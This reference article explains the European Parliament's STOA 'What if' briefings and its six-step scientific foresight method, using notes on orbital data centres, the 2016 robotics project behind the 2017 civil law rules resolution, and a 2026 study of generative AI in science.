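# The European Parliament's "What if" briefings and its scientific foresight method, applied to AI

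## What is a "What if" briefing, and how is one written?

A "What if" briefing is a short note on one new or emerging technology for members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and their staff. The title is always a question, such as "What if your shopping were delivered by drones?" Researchers write the briefings in the Scientific Foresight Unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The unit also staffs the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a body of MEPs that commissions studies of new technologies. The panel is still abbreviated STOA, from its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The series began in 2015 and has regularly covered AI.

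STOA's 27 members are politicians. According to STOA's *History and mission*, eleven of the Parliament's permanent committees, including agriculture, legal affairs and transport, nominate them for renewable terms of two and a half years. The Parliament launched STOA as a pilot project in March 1987, after adopting a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr, and made it permanent in September 1988. In October 2024 the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German MEP from the centre-right EPP group, as chair. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) reports Ehler's argument that foresight matters more than ever because the Parliament is regulating several transitions at the same time. On its web page *AI-related activities*, the panel calls AI a perfect example of the need for scientific foresight, since until recently companies were deploying it mostly in a legal vacuum.

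### From a report to a series

The notes grew out of a longer report of January 2015, *Ten technologies which could change our lives* (Van Woensel, Archer and colleagues, 2015), whose subjects ranged from open online courses to storing electricity as hydrogen. Lieve Van Woensel headed the Scientific Foresight Service, then a new part of the unit. In a blog post of the same title, Van Woensel and Archer (2015) explained that each chapter combined a summary of the technology with its "expected" and "unexpected" impacts, a brief legal analysis and some "What if?" questions for the reader. On police drones, for example, they looked beyond cost and safety to ask whether drones would make policing more impersonal, and how that would affect relations between the state and its citizens.

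Seven months later, the questions had become a separate series. Van Woensel and Garrido-Lestache (2015), in *‘What if …?’, an EPRS publication on techno-scientific issues for non-experts*, announced that the first note, on delivery drones, had come out in May and that a new one would follow every month from September. They described the notes as "teasers and awareness-raisers". The notes were originally a way into the longer foresight method. An MEP who had read one could ask the unit a more precise question, and the unit could then answer it with a full foresight project, in which experts build scenarios and draw policy options from them.

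It is doubtful that the unit kept to its monthly schedule. European Sources Online's *At a Glance*, a library catalogue run from Cardiff, had 21 entries for the series up to October 2018, about half of what a monthly note since summer 2015 would have produced. The ten latest entries are spread over seventeen months, with no more than one in any month. The librarians may have missed some notes, so the count is a minimum. Van Woensel and Boone (2019) still called the publications monthly in *What if policy anticipated advances in science and technology?*

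The unit freely reused its material. *Ten more technologies which could change our lives* (Kurrer and Tarlton, 2017) covered magnetic-levitation trains and organoids (miniature organs that scientists grow from cells), and within a year both were the subjects of "What if" notes, one on levitating trains and one on "mini-brains" and dementia. The European Parliamentary Research Service also released audio versions, and 35 of the 40 episodes listed in its *EPRS Science and Technology podcasts* have "What if" titles. No episode lasts longer than seven minutes. Written "What ifs" still made up five of the ten latest STOA publications listed on the European Parliament's website at the start of May 2026.

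### The template

The 2015 notes had four parts: a description of the technology, a summary of what researchers and companies expected of it, a discussion of ethical and social concerns and unexpected impacts, and a closing section on "anticipatory law-making". The current layout is slightly simpler. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026) has a summary of a few sentences, an introduction on the state of the science, and two headed sections, "Potential impacts and developments" and "Anticipatory policymaking". The PDF, in the EPRS's "At a glance" format, has three pages of text and a fourth for contact details. Instead of a bibliography, it has nearly fifty links in the text to space agencies, journals, newspapers and company websites, including three to other STOA notes.

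In Van Woensel and Boone's method, the analyst writes the impacts section by examining the technology from seven viewpoints (social, technological, economic, environmental, political and legal, ethical, demographic) and from the positions of different stakeholders. The analyst considers both intended and unintended uses and effects, including misuse, side effects that trouble only one group, and creative uses nobody planned. Van Woensel and Boone conceded that some impacts will always remain unforeseen. Some notes also give certain viewpoints more space than others. Vale's covers engineering, cost, environment and law thoroughly but contains almost nothing on ethics or demography.

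In the last section, the analyst sets out what MEPs might do. Van Woensel and Boone gave three examples from earlier notes. On blockchain voting, the author identified areas of European law that the procedure would have to satisfy, such as data protection for voters. On cameras that read emotions, the option was for MEPs to take an active part in drawing up the EU's rules and guidelines for AI. On gene drives, which spread a modified gene through a wild population, the author reported scientists' calls for a risk assessment framework and a ban on exploiting the technique for profit. The first example lists legal requirements, while the third comes close to a recommendation, although the unit attributes it to scientists.

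Van Woensel and Boone wrote that analysts stay neutral and that MEPs decide which futures are desirable. By 2026 the unit had put this into a standard purpose statement, which appears near the top of the web version of Vale's note. According to the statement, "What ifs" should summarise the state of the science accurately, in an accessible and engaging way, and consider impacts and how the Parliament may react, but they "do not aim to be and cannot be prescriptive". The 2015 announcement had been more ambitious, with a promise of "legislative pathways" for softening a technology's bad effects. The PDF of Vale's note omits the purpose statement but includes a disclaimer that the content is the author's sole responsibility and that the opinions in it should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. A "What if" note is therefore weak evidence of what the Parliament thinks about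 AI, though it is better evidence of what one of its analysts thought MEPs should know.

### Who chooses, signs and checks

Signing is the simplest part. Vale's name and unit stand under the title, and the author takes responsibility in the disclaimer.

It is less clear who chooses the subjects. Van Woensel and Garrido-Lestache gave relevance to EU politics, citizens and national constituencies as the criterion, but did not say who applies it. According to STOA's description of its mission, the panel decides on all STOA's activities, and any MEP may propose one. Read literally, that would cover the notes, but it fits large studies and workshops better than a three-page text, and neither the 2015 announcement nor the 2019 account mentions a vote on topics. The staff probably propose most of them, but the unit has not documented this.

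There is even less information on how the notes are checked. MEPs do see commissioned studies before they are finalised. In the minutes of its meeting of 29 February 2024, STOA (2024) recorded that the panel heard two authors present preliminary findings from their study on Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and then asked the secretariat to finalise the text. For another study, members first sent the author written questions. Five panel members were on the attendance list, so this scrutiny should not be overrated. The unit has described no equivalent step for the "What if" notes, and no outside review. Presumably a colleague or the head of unit reads them before publication. In practice, the reader's main safeguard is the links, which allow anyone to trace a figure to its source.

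### A worked example: data centres in orbit

The note on space data centres, which Vale also published as a blog post on 8 April 2026, is a good example of a "What if" briefing because its subject sounds like science fiction and its argument is mostly arithmetic and law.

Vale starts with electricity. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's supply and 2% of the EU's, and their consumption is growing by 12% a year, which would double it in about six years. They are also concentrated in certain places, and in Ireland they use over 20% of the country's electricity. Vale cautions that demand may not grow as forecast, because investment in AI might be a bubble, other kinds of model with different computing needs may replace today's large language models, and new chips may use less energy. Still, the pressure on electricity supply is enough for companies to consider putting data centres in space,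 where sunlight is free and abundant. SpaceX, which has merged with the AI company xAI, has asked to put a million satellites in orbit. Google has a project called Suncatcher, China has launched pilot satellites, and the EU has paid for a feasibility study, ASCEND, which aims at a working system from 2030.

The idea then depends on getting the hardware into orbit. Reusable rockets have cut the launch price to several thousand euros per kilo of payload, and the European Space Agency is aiming for €280 with a new super-heavy launcher. A 1-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest now under construction on the ground, could need more than 10,000 tons of payload. Vale does not multiply the two figures, so the calculations below are this reference's own. They use €3,000 and €5,000 for "several thousand" and assume that satellites last five years, so the operator replaces a fifth of the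 mass every year.

| Launch price per kilo | Launching 10,000 tons | Replacing a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| €280 (the agency's target) | €2.8 billion | €0.56 billion |
| €3,000 | €30 billion | €6 billion |
| €5,000 | €50 billion | €10 billion |

The target price would cut the launch bill to between a tenth and an eighteenth of what it is now, but the rockets have to exist first. Vale puts 10,000 tons at over three times the payload that the whole world launched in 2025, when around 300 launches carried an average of no more than about 11 tons each. Vale also expects a complete data centre to need more than a hundred launches. If that centre also weighs 10,000 tons, each rocket would have to lift about 100 tons. Launch sites and liquid oxygen could also run short.

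Powering a data centre in orbit is easier than cooling it. The best orbit follows the line between day and night, so that one side of the satellite always faces the sun and the other stays dark. The solar panels would be enormous. The startup Starcloud envisages a square 4 km on each side for a 5-gigawatt centre. Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. The usual solution is to pump a coolant such as ammonia through large radiators that point at deep space. These would be about as big as the solar panels and considerably heavier, and one meteoroid strike could drain the coolant and wreck the electronics. Hotter radiators could be much smaller, because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A radiator at 77°C sheds about 85% more heat than one of the same size at 27°C.

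Radiation, the other physical threat, flips bits at random and wears chips out over time. Vale finds the early results promising, including those from an Nvidia H100 chip that Starcloud has put in orbit, but an operator would still need shielding, error correction and spare components. Chips under heavy AI workloads fail fairly often even on the ground. In orbit that means a working life of a few years, after which somebody has to replace the satellite or send a robot to repair it, and the robots are not ready. Fast optical links also need satellites to fly close together, hundreds of metres apart in Google's plans, so they have to coordinate every manoeuvre to avoid debris.

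Vale considers none of these obstacles insurmountable. The main hurdle is cost, which a "mildly optimistic" estimate puts at around three times that of a data centre on the ground, and Vale notes that opinions differ on whether even this much optimism is justified. The figure deserves caution because the link behind it appears to lead to an individual's web page, not to an agency or a journal. Vale says that whether the gap closes depends heavily on launch prices, but cheaper launches are probably not enough by themselves. *Space-Based Data Centres*, a summary of a cost model from the Technical University of Munich, lists three economic barriers for a 1-gigawatt centre: the price of the computing hardware, its lifespan under radiation, and launch. Cheaper launches would not address the first two, and if the chips fail after a few years, the operator has to buy replacements as well as launch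 them. The Munich team thinks orbital data centres could become economically viable with progress on all three.

The legal part of the note gives an MEP something to act on. Under the Outer Space Treaty, drafted in the 1960s, no country has sovereignty in space, and the state that launches an object is responsible and liable for it. The treaty does not explicitly cover data. Its Article VIII covers jurisdiction over a space object and any personnel on it, and some stakeholders want regulators to build on that with a "digital flag state", similar to a ship's flag state. European law has a similar gap. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries", but it is unclear what that means for a server that is in no country. The new UN convention on cybercrime extends jurisdiction to ships and aircraft but not to satellites.

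Vale's most concrete suggestion, in a note that avoids prescribing policy, concerns the EU's proposed Space Act. Extending the Act's definition of space-based data to include data that comes from the ground and is only processed in orbit "could offer additional clarity". Vale raises open questions about the environment but offers no option. Lifetime emissions may exceed those of a data centre on the ground, and scientists still understand little about how large numbers of satellites burning up would affect the upper atmosphere. Vale also leaves open the problem of crowding in low Earth orbit, where no international body allocates places directly. The International Telecommunication Union does so only indirectly, by assigning radio frequencies, generally to whoever applies first, and SpaceX alone plans a million satellites.

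## How does STOA's scientific foresight method work?

The full method has six steps, starting with choosing a topic and ending with giving MEPs something they can act on. In between, experts discuss what might go well or badly, writers turn the discussion into several imagined futures, and analysts compare those futures with existing law. Van Woensel and Vrščaj proposed the method in *Towards Scientific Foresight in the European Parliament* (2015). STOA has since used it on subjects ranging from robots to aids for disabled people.

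### Why the Parliament wanted its own foresight

The Commission normally proposes EU laws, so MEPs who wait for a proposal start from the Commission's definition of the problem. Paul Rübig, an Austrian MEP who became STOA's chair in October 2014, wrote in a chapter of *Future directions for scientific advice in Europe* that the Parliament was "vigorously claiming" a more active part in the whole policy cycle, including the early phase when institutions decide what to legislate about. STOA's outgoing panel had therefore endorsed an action plan that gave it an "explicit foresight role" in science and technology. The staff unit took its present name and gained a foresight service. Rübig admitted that this was partly a change of labels, since STOA had effectively been doing foresight in its studies already.

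MEPs also needed the help. In another chapter of the same book, Vladimír Šucha and colleagues from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, write that six of the 736 MEPs in the parliamentary term that ended in 2014 were trained scientists.

Van Woensel and Vrščaj were more concerned with side effects. Cars shortened journeys but also brought pollution and accidents, and the internet changed how people speak and what they value in a relationship. They wanted MEPs to consider such side effects while setting the agenda, when there is still time to influence those effects. The panel discussed their approach in Strasbourg on 15 January 2015.

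### The six steps

The table lists the steps under the unit's own names, with inputs and outputs as STOA and its contractors have handled them in practice.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Topic selection | Suggestions from MEPs, STOA events, scans of news and social media | A technology that could disrupt society |
| Horizon scanning | Research literature, current rules, interviews, surveys | An account of current trends and the impacts people already expect |
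| 360° envisioning | That account, and a group of experts and stakeholders | Long lists of hopes and fears, which the team groups into key factors |
| Scenario development | The key factors | Several stories about the future |
| Legislative backcasting | The scenarios and the existing body of law | Legal issues that will need attention, and the options open today |
| Sense-making for empowering MEPs | Opportunities, challenges, legal and ethical reflections | Guidance that MEPs can use in their current work |

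A project on assistive technologies, such as hearing aids and screen readers, illustrates the middle steps. The subject came out of a STOA event in June 2015. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities* (2018), the team reviewed existing and future devices, compared the rules in Germany, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden, interviewed experts, held a workshop and surveyed disabled people about their needs. Fraunhofer ISI, one of the German institutes involved, describes the envisioning step on its project page, *Assistive technologies for the inclusion of people with disabilities*. The horizon scan had collected the impacts that people in the field considered plausible. In the envisioning step, the team checked those assumptions and widened the search to whatever was possible, including effects on people without disabilities.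 It then condensed the results into key factors and used these to make four written scenarios and a short film.

The foresight project ran from February 2016 to September 2017. Rübig had wanted STOA to move towards shorter studies, and expected every study launched in 2014 to take less than nine months. A project of over a year and a half is hard to fit into that plan. The research service was still calling the method "fledgling" when it published the results.

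Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), describing the method in practice in *Foresight*, emphasise the discussion in the third step. A facilitator runs it as a brainstorming session. Technical experts describe the state of the art and discuss its possible impacts with people from other disciplines, especially social scientists. Stakeholders also take part. The session usually produces long lists of possible effects, both intended and unintended. Professional scenario developers then help to write a set of contrasting futures, and the team identifies opportunities and challenges in them to present to MEPs.

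Horizon scanning can also help STOA choose topics. STOA (2017) reported an exercise that searched tweets and news articles for prominent topics, then measured controversy over 24 technologies on Twitter. The software distinguished seven groups of participants, including academia, industry, the media and private individuals. Each topic's score drew on the amount of activity, the controversy within the topic and the disagreement between groups. STOA then picked five of the more controversial topics that it had not yet studied in depth, including big data and gene technology.

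The result is less objective than it looks, because STOA had chosen the 24 candidates by "experience and intuition", and the controversy scores could only rank subjects that somebody there already thought important. Arguments on Twitter are also a poor guide to technologies that hardly anyone has heard of yet. A better scan would run continuously, but STOA's *A framework for foresight intelligence* says the panel lacks the staff and expertise to do this. For that study, STOA used an outside service, Futures Platform, to produce five scans on subjects such as food, geoengineering and the world after Covid-19.

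### Seven viewpoints on a child in a car

The envisioning step uses a checklist called STEEPED, after the initials of its seven viewpoints. Analysts also use these viewpoints for the impacts section of a "What if" note. In a foresight project, a whole group works through them.

Van Woensel and Vrščaj's best example is a self-driving car that takes a child to school alone. They did not apply the checklist to it, but they mentioned savings in fuel and time, greater safety for drivers and pedestrians, and the question of who is responsible for damage or a security failure. The other entries in this table are illustrations.

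| Viewpoint | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Children whose parents cannot drive can reach a distant school | Children no longer walk to school with friends |
| Technological | Fewer crashes | A security failure strands a child with no adult in the car |
| Economic | Parents save time | Only richer families can afford it |
| Environmental | Each car uses less fuel | Cars drive home empty and add to traffic |
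| Political and legal | The same rules apply across the EU | Nobody knows who is responsible for damage |
| Ethical | Children become more independent | Parents monitor every minute of the journey |
| Demographic | Families can stay in villages that have lost their school | The school bus loses its passengers, and older villagers lose the bus |

Some entries affect others. Suppose the school is 3 km away and the car goes home after each trip. It covers 12 km a day, half of it empty, or 2,160 km over 180 school days. If a parent used to drive the same two round trips, the distance is unchanged and better fuel efficiency saves fuel, but if the child used to walk, all of it is extra traffic. An engineer looking only at fuel per kilometre would miss this, which is a good reason for the discussion to include someone who studies how families travel.

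The example was meant to explain soft impacts. In 2015, Van Woensel and Vrščaj used the term for effects that nobody can calculate as they would a health risk, and for effects with no direct link between cause and consequence, so that it is impossible to say who is responsible. The car fits the second part of this definition better than the first, because insurers can count crashes and put a price on injuries, even if lawyers then argue about who should pay. A change in what people expect of parents would fit the first part. Once the car is safer than most drivers, a mother who insists on driving her son herself might seem reckless. Van Woensel and Joseph later made the term less clear by naming health, environment and safety as examples of what soft impacts affect, since these are often easier to measure.

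### From scenarios back to law

Backcasting usually means starting from a desired future and working out what would have to happen to reach it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab lists this separately from stress-testing, in which analysts test a policy against each scenario to see where it works, where it fails and what would have to change. STOA's "legislative backcasting" combines the two but is closer to stress-testing. *Evidence for policy-making*, a 2021 European Parliament briefing, describes it as taking the scenarios back to the body of legislative texts, and says that this makes the assessment of policy options more trustworthy. The method still involves choosing between futures, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) also expected MEPs to look for ways to reach the most desirable futures and avoid undesirable ones.

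For the school run, one scenario might have most children over eight travelling alone in self-driving cars, and another might have cities keeping such cars away from schools after a fatal accident. A rule that every car must have a licensed driver would be unworkable in the first scenario but would cause no trouble near schools in the second. A rule that makes the owner pay for all damage could work in both, but in the first, a parent sitting in an office would have to pay for a fault in the manufacturer's software. The analyst would list both rules as issues for MEPs.

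STOA's first foresight project, on robotics, stopped at such a list. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) identified legal issues that would probably need attention, but did not try to decide in advance whether to address them through a new EU law, a change to an existing one, national legislation, an international convention or a technical standard. Leaving that choice open protects the unit's neutrality, but it also leaves much of the difficult work to the committee.

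The Parliament has since developed stress-testing into a separate method. The Parliament's *How to stress-test EU policies* draws on experience in Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and sets out a procedure that could become part of normal lawmaking and scrutiny. Parliament researchers tried it on three policy areas, including robotics and AI.

### Objections and replies

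Ten car engineers would fill in the STEEPED table with different hopes and fears than ten primary school teachers would, and whatever the group overlooks will probably be missing from the scenarios too. A checklist can make sure that somebody brings up demography, but not that anyone present knows much about it. It therefore can't guarantee multiple perspectives or ensure that the group explores "all possible outcomes", although Van Woensel and Joseph thought it did both. Van Woensel conceded this two years later, in her article with Boone.

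Bias became a main subject of Van Woensel's later work, beginning with the book *A Bias Radar for Responsible Policy-Making* (2020). The Science for Policy podcast's *Lieve Van Woensel on foresight* (2022) presents foresight as a way for scientific advisers to find their blind spots and trace the indirect effects of apparently harmless policies. In *Foresight in EU policy‐making*, Van Woensel (2024) urges analysts to acknowledge their biases and assumptions and to bring in diverse perspectives. Amuso and Van Woensel (2025) discuss stakeholder mapping in the STOA unit, which means working out who has an interest in a subject. Mapping stakeholders is probably more useful than acknowledging assumptions, because the members of a group can be open about their assumptions and still all share them. The assistive technologies team addressed this problem more directly by surveying disabled people.

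Another complaint is that the scenarios come without probabilities, although MEPs have limited time and must decide which futures to prepare for. The usual defence is that nobody can justify a precise probability for life in 2050, and that a law which works in every scenario is a good choice whatever the odds. This is true, but many choices do depend on the odds. Suppose there are four scenarios. Law A brings a benefit of 1 in each of them, while law B brings a benefit of 3 in three of them and a loss of 6 in the fourth. If the fourth has probability *p*, the average result of law B is 3(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 3 − 9*p*. That beats law A only if *p* is below two ninths, about 22%. An MEP who votes for B is therefore assuming that the fourth scenario is unlikely, even if nobody has estimated its probability. *Evidence for policy-making* expects horizon scanners to consider what is plausible and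 what is less likely. Ranking the finished scenarios by likelihood, even roughly, would help.

It is also hard to tell whether foresight has worked. Van Woensel and Vrščaj promised a thorough assessment of the first pilot projects and planned to submit the method to a peer-reviewed journal. The evidence Van Woensel and Joseph gave in 2017 was that the robotics project had helped MEPs prepare a resolution and had contributed to a public debate about taxing robots. This shows that people used the study, but does not prove that it anticipated the right problems. Testing that would require comparing the hopes and fears in the study with what happened years later. Even then the result would be ambiguous, because a fear that never came true may have been mistaken, or the law may have dealt with it in time.

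### What fits into a short note

A "What if" note has room for some of these steps. The title gives the topic, and the introduction is a small horizon scan by one analyst, using published sources. The impacts section corresponds to the envisioning step, but without the group, so the objection about who is in the room is stronger. The pages on anticipatory policymaking are a brief form of legislative backcasting, as in Vale's comparison of orbital data centres with the Outer Space Treaty and the GDPR. An even shorter format has room for little more than one hope and one fear. For example, *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016) introduces a podcast with the question of whether intelligent robots would make people safer or whether the robots' vulnerabilities would cause more problems than the robots solved.

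The notes leave out scenarios. The template has no section for them, and Vale's note contains none, although it has the material. Demand for AI computing may keep growing or the investment bubble may burst, and launch prices may fall sharply or stay high. Combining these two uncertainties would give four futures in which to test the proposed Space Act. Vale mentions them separately, as reasons for caution about a single future in which data centres move into orbit. An MEP who wanted to know how the Act would fare in all four futures would have to ask the unit for a full foresight project.

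## What did the full method produce on robots and on AI in science?

STOA's first full foresight project, published in June 2016, was about robots. Ten years later the panel received another on how generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is affecting science. The robotics project served a committee that was already preparing recommendations for new law when the project began, so it is the better test of whether foresight changes anything.

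### The robotics pilot

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had a working group on robotics, chaired by the Luxembourg MEP Mady Delvaux, and it asked STOA for evidence. Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016) describe the resulting study, *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, in *How will robots change our lives?* Cyber-physical systems are networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world, such as self-driving cars. The team looked ahead as far as 2050.

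Experts first wrote short briefing papers on seven areas of use: disability and daily life, healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, energy and other critical infrastructure, transport, and public security. *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016), for example, covered security in about ten pages. Technical experts and social scientists then discussed the possible impacts, and the team wrote exploratory scenarios intended to bring out worries rather than recommend a future.

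The scenarios had little visible effect on the conclusions, which are cautious for a study that looked 34 years ahead. A good lawyer could have written most of the conclusions without scenarios. Van Woensel and colleagues list areas of law that the machines will affect (accountability, liability, data ownership and privacy) without mentioning any particular future. Their firmest conclusion is that safety rules need updating, because machines will increasingly work close to people.

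The summary published with Henshaw and van Barneveld's chapter gives a reason for the caution. Many effects of these machines are hard to turn into legislation, because people disagree about whether the effects are harmful, who is accountable for them and whether they are a public matter at all. If an old man grows fond of his care robot, for example, his daughter may find this sad while he does not, and it is hard to say what a law should do about it. In 2017 MEPs did ask for "special attention" to emotional attachment to robots among children, the elderly and disabled people. They gave no source for the idea, so it is unclear whether it came from the study.

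### Did the study shape the 2017 resolution?

The MEPs' request appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament to ask the Commission to propose a law. Van Woensel and Joseph credited the pilot with helping the committee and the working group prepare the resolution, but the order of events complicates that claim.

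| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2016 | Envisioning workshop in Brussels |
| 18 February 2016 | Scenario workshop |
| 31 May 2016 | Delvaux's draft report |
| June 2016 | STOA publishes the study and a policy briefing |
| 27 January 2017 | The committee's final report |
| 16 February 2017 | The full Parliament adopts the resolution |

The workshop dates come from two Maastricht University activity records, *STOA, European Parliament* and *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems*. The other dates are on the documents themselves, including the European Parliament's draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), and its committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

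Delvaux therefore finished the draft, which already contained most of the main proposals, before STOA published the study. Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots* lists a register of smart robots, rules on liability, access to source code and a duty on companies to disclose their use of robots and AI. By June the campaign group Alliance VITA had quoted the draft's most controversial passage, on giving advanced robots their own legal status, in *Humanoid robots to be classified as “electronic people”?* (2016). None of this can have come from the published study, but it could have come from the study's two workshops, since both took place months before the draft, and the working group's debates fed into Delvaux's text.

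The best evidence for STOA's claim is in the resolution itself. MEPs cite the study near the top, which is as much a courtesy as proof of use, but they also write that they drew up the annexed Charter on Robotics "with the assistance of the Scientific Foresight Unit". The charter contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The European Parliament's own policy department noted, in a study welcoming the charter, that it too was in the draft. The unit's staff therefore probably influenced the text more by working with MEPs during the drafting than through the finished study.

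Van Woensel and colleagues at STOA made a smaller claim in June 2016, suggesting that the study might help other committees write their opinions on the draft. They aimed the policy briefing at eight committees, including Legal Affairs. Of the other seven, five gave opinions listed in the resolution, while agriculture and trade did not. The environment committee also gave one, although it was not among the eight. This shows that the unit guessed the audience fairly well, but a committee can write an opinion without reading the briefing. To prove that the briefing helped, one would have to find arguments in the opinions that appear in the briefing but not in the draft.

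One important passage changed after the draft. In the draft, as quoted by Alliance VITA, the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons" with "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused. The adopted version, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, made this status an option for "the long run" and dropped the rights. The policy department's study is more likely than STOA's to have influenced this change, since it had urged MEPs to resist a legal personality "based on science fiction". The legal news site Out-Law reported the objection that such a status would demote humans to the rank of machines. It also reported that, in the meantime, MEPs proposed either strict liability, where a victim need not prove fault, or a risk management approach, where the person best placed to reduce the risk would pay.

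The two documents also covered different periods. STOA's team had explored developments up to 2050, while the committee asked for a law on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", according to the European Parliament's summary of its report. That period would end between 2027 and 2032, so MEPs understandably had less use for the more distant half of the foresight.

### What became of the proposals

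Almost ten years after the vote, the EU has put several of the practical ideas into law in some form, but it has dropped the idea of a robot as a person.

| Proposal in the resolution | What happened |
|---|---|
| Electronic persons | In 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality |
| New liability rules | A 2024 directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. The Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025 |
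| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No EU-wide scheme for robots |
| A register of advanced robots | The AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems |
| A "black box" that records a robot's decisions | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs |
| An EU agency for robotics and AI | No agency, but the Commission opened an AI Office in 2024 |
| Codes of conduct and licences | An expert group wrote voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019. There are no licences |

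The resemblance to the AI Act is real, but it is weak evidence of influence. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, such as hiring or policing, and most of those systems have no physical form. By the time the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, many governments and expert groups had also been asking for logs and human oversight.

Van Woensel and Joseph also credited the pilot with inspiring the debate about a robot tax, but here too Delvaux's draft came first. It had raised the possibility of making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, with taxes and social security contributions in mind. The Parliament rejected a robot tax on the day it adopted the resolution. The study may have helped keep the argument going, which is a modest success for foresight, but it did not persuade a majority.

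### From a workshop to a study of AI in science

The project on science began with a workshop on 29 April 2025. According to García Higuera (2025), in *Generative AI and scientific development*, the first panel focused on how AI could speed up European research, and a Commission director described efforts to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The second panel discussed how AI affects communication between scientists. Lex Bouter of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam spoke about research integrity, and Elizabeth Gadd, from a coalition for reforming research assessment, asked for better ways to evaluate research. Ana Vasconcelos, a Portuguese MEP, raised the problem of fake publications. Lina Gálvez, a vice-chair of STOA, closed the event by announcing the study. She reasoned that because the Commission was already promoting AI in science, STOA could add more by examining AI's effects on open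 science, the free sharing of papers, data and code.

Researchers searched 146,000 peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's papers, for words that chatbots overuse, such as "commendable" and "meticulous". *Generative AI in science* (2025), a European Science-Media Hub article written for the workshop, reports that chatbots had substantially modified 17% of the reviews, which overstates the result. The researchers estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences might have come from chatbots, and they saw no similar rise at the Nature journals. Computer scientists who study AI are probably not typical of scientists as a whole.

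The study plan, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, had three parts:

1. Desk research on EU policies, STOA workshops and other documents from 2019 to 2025.
2. A one-day workshop at which five to eight people would create scenarios together and assess them with the STEEPED checklist.
3. A register of risks, followed by policy options for the committees that deal with research and industry, the internal market, and culture.

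The plan describes the study as exploratory, with no hypotheses to confirm. That is reasonable for work on the 2030s, but it means no result could have shown the team was wrong.

### When AI reads the paper first

The scenarios came from twelve invited experts, and Priess Buchheit, Marušić and colleagues published them as a collection. They are set around the mid-2030s and range from better collaboration to a collapse of trust in knowledge. In one scenario, peer review has changed completely. Researchers put a package of data, code, methods and a written interpretation into an open repository instead of sending a finished manuscript to a journal, and anyone can read the package immediately.

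Before human reviewers see the package, a certified AI system checks its statistics, the consistency of its methods and whether the work is reproducible, and compares it with the existing literature. The AI's report is public, but the AI does not decide whether to accept the work. Human reviewers from open pools maintained by the research community then concentrate on what the results mean, whether the work is ethical and why it matters to society. They usually sign their reviews and can update them later. People come to base their trust in the work on this visible history instead of a journal's prestige.

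This arrangement would appeal to researchers who have waited eight months for two short reviews, but the AI would influence the human reviewers even without a vote. As an invented example, suppose it examines 1,000 packages, of which 50 contain a serious error, and it finds 80% of the errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound packages. It would then flag 40 bad packages and about 48 good ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The other ten bad packages would reach reviewers with a clean report, and reviewers who had been told to concentrate on interpretation might not recheck the statistics. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but whoever certifies it would have to decide how to balance missed errors against false alarms, which is a matter for public policy as well as for engineers.

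### The five priority risks

Julia Priess-Buchheit, a professor at Kiel University, coordinated the study and presented its approach in an interview, the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026). She said the report identifies five priority risks and named the one she considers the biggest gap in European research, "inequity of access in the research ecosystem". She means more than paywalls, since a university may be able to read every paper and still lack the skills, computing infrastructure and staff to check an AI system's analysis of those papers.

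A Spanish summary, Universo Abierto's *Ciencia abierta e inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), describes four other problems without labelling them as priority risks. They are the likeliest candidates for the rest of the list:

- Loss of provenance. Readers cannot tell which claims come from original research and which an AI system has altered or made up.
- Synthetic overload. AI produces papers and summaries faster than reviewers and editors can check them.
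- Dependence on opaque technology. Scientists rely on commercial models whose workings they can't inspect.
- Weaker reproducibility. Other researchers cannot reconstruct an analysis if nobody recorded what the AI did.

Universo Abierto, a library blog at the University of Salamanca, is a second-hand source. Its link to the study includes a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so a chatbot may have written part of the summary.

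Priess-Buchheit's answer to most of these problems is transparency. In the interview, she said researchers should show which data, methods and tools they used, and under whose responsibility. The scenario collection does not quite meet this standard. Its contributors say generative AI was already part of so many of their working processes that they would not list individual tools, and they used small logos to mark where no AI was involved. Twelve specialists in the subject found it impractical to list their tools, which suggests that a strict disclosure rule would be hard to follow. A law that required every European researcher to list theirs would probably produce a lot of meaningless forms.

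### Plan and final study

The study came out in 2026 under almost the same main title as the plan, but Universo Abierto gives its subtitle as "Policy options for reliable research". The working subtitle, "A 360° STEEPED Foresight and Policy Analysis for the EU", had named the method. The plan was for a group of five to eight people to create scenarios together in a room. Instead, experts wrote individual scenarios. Twelve contributors signed the collection, and the same twelve wrote the final study.

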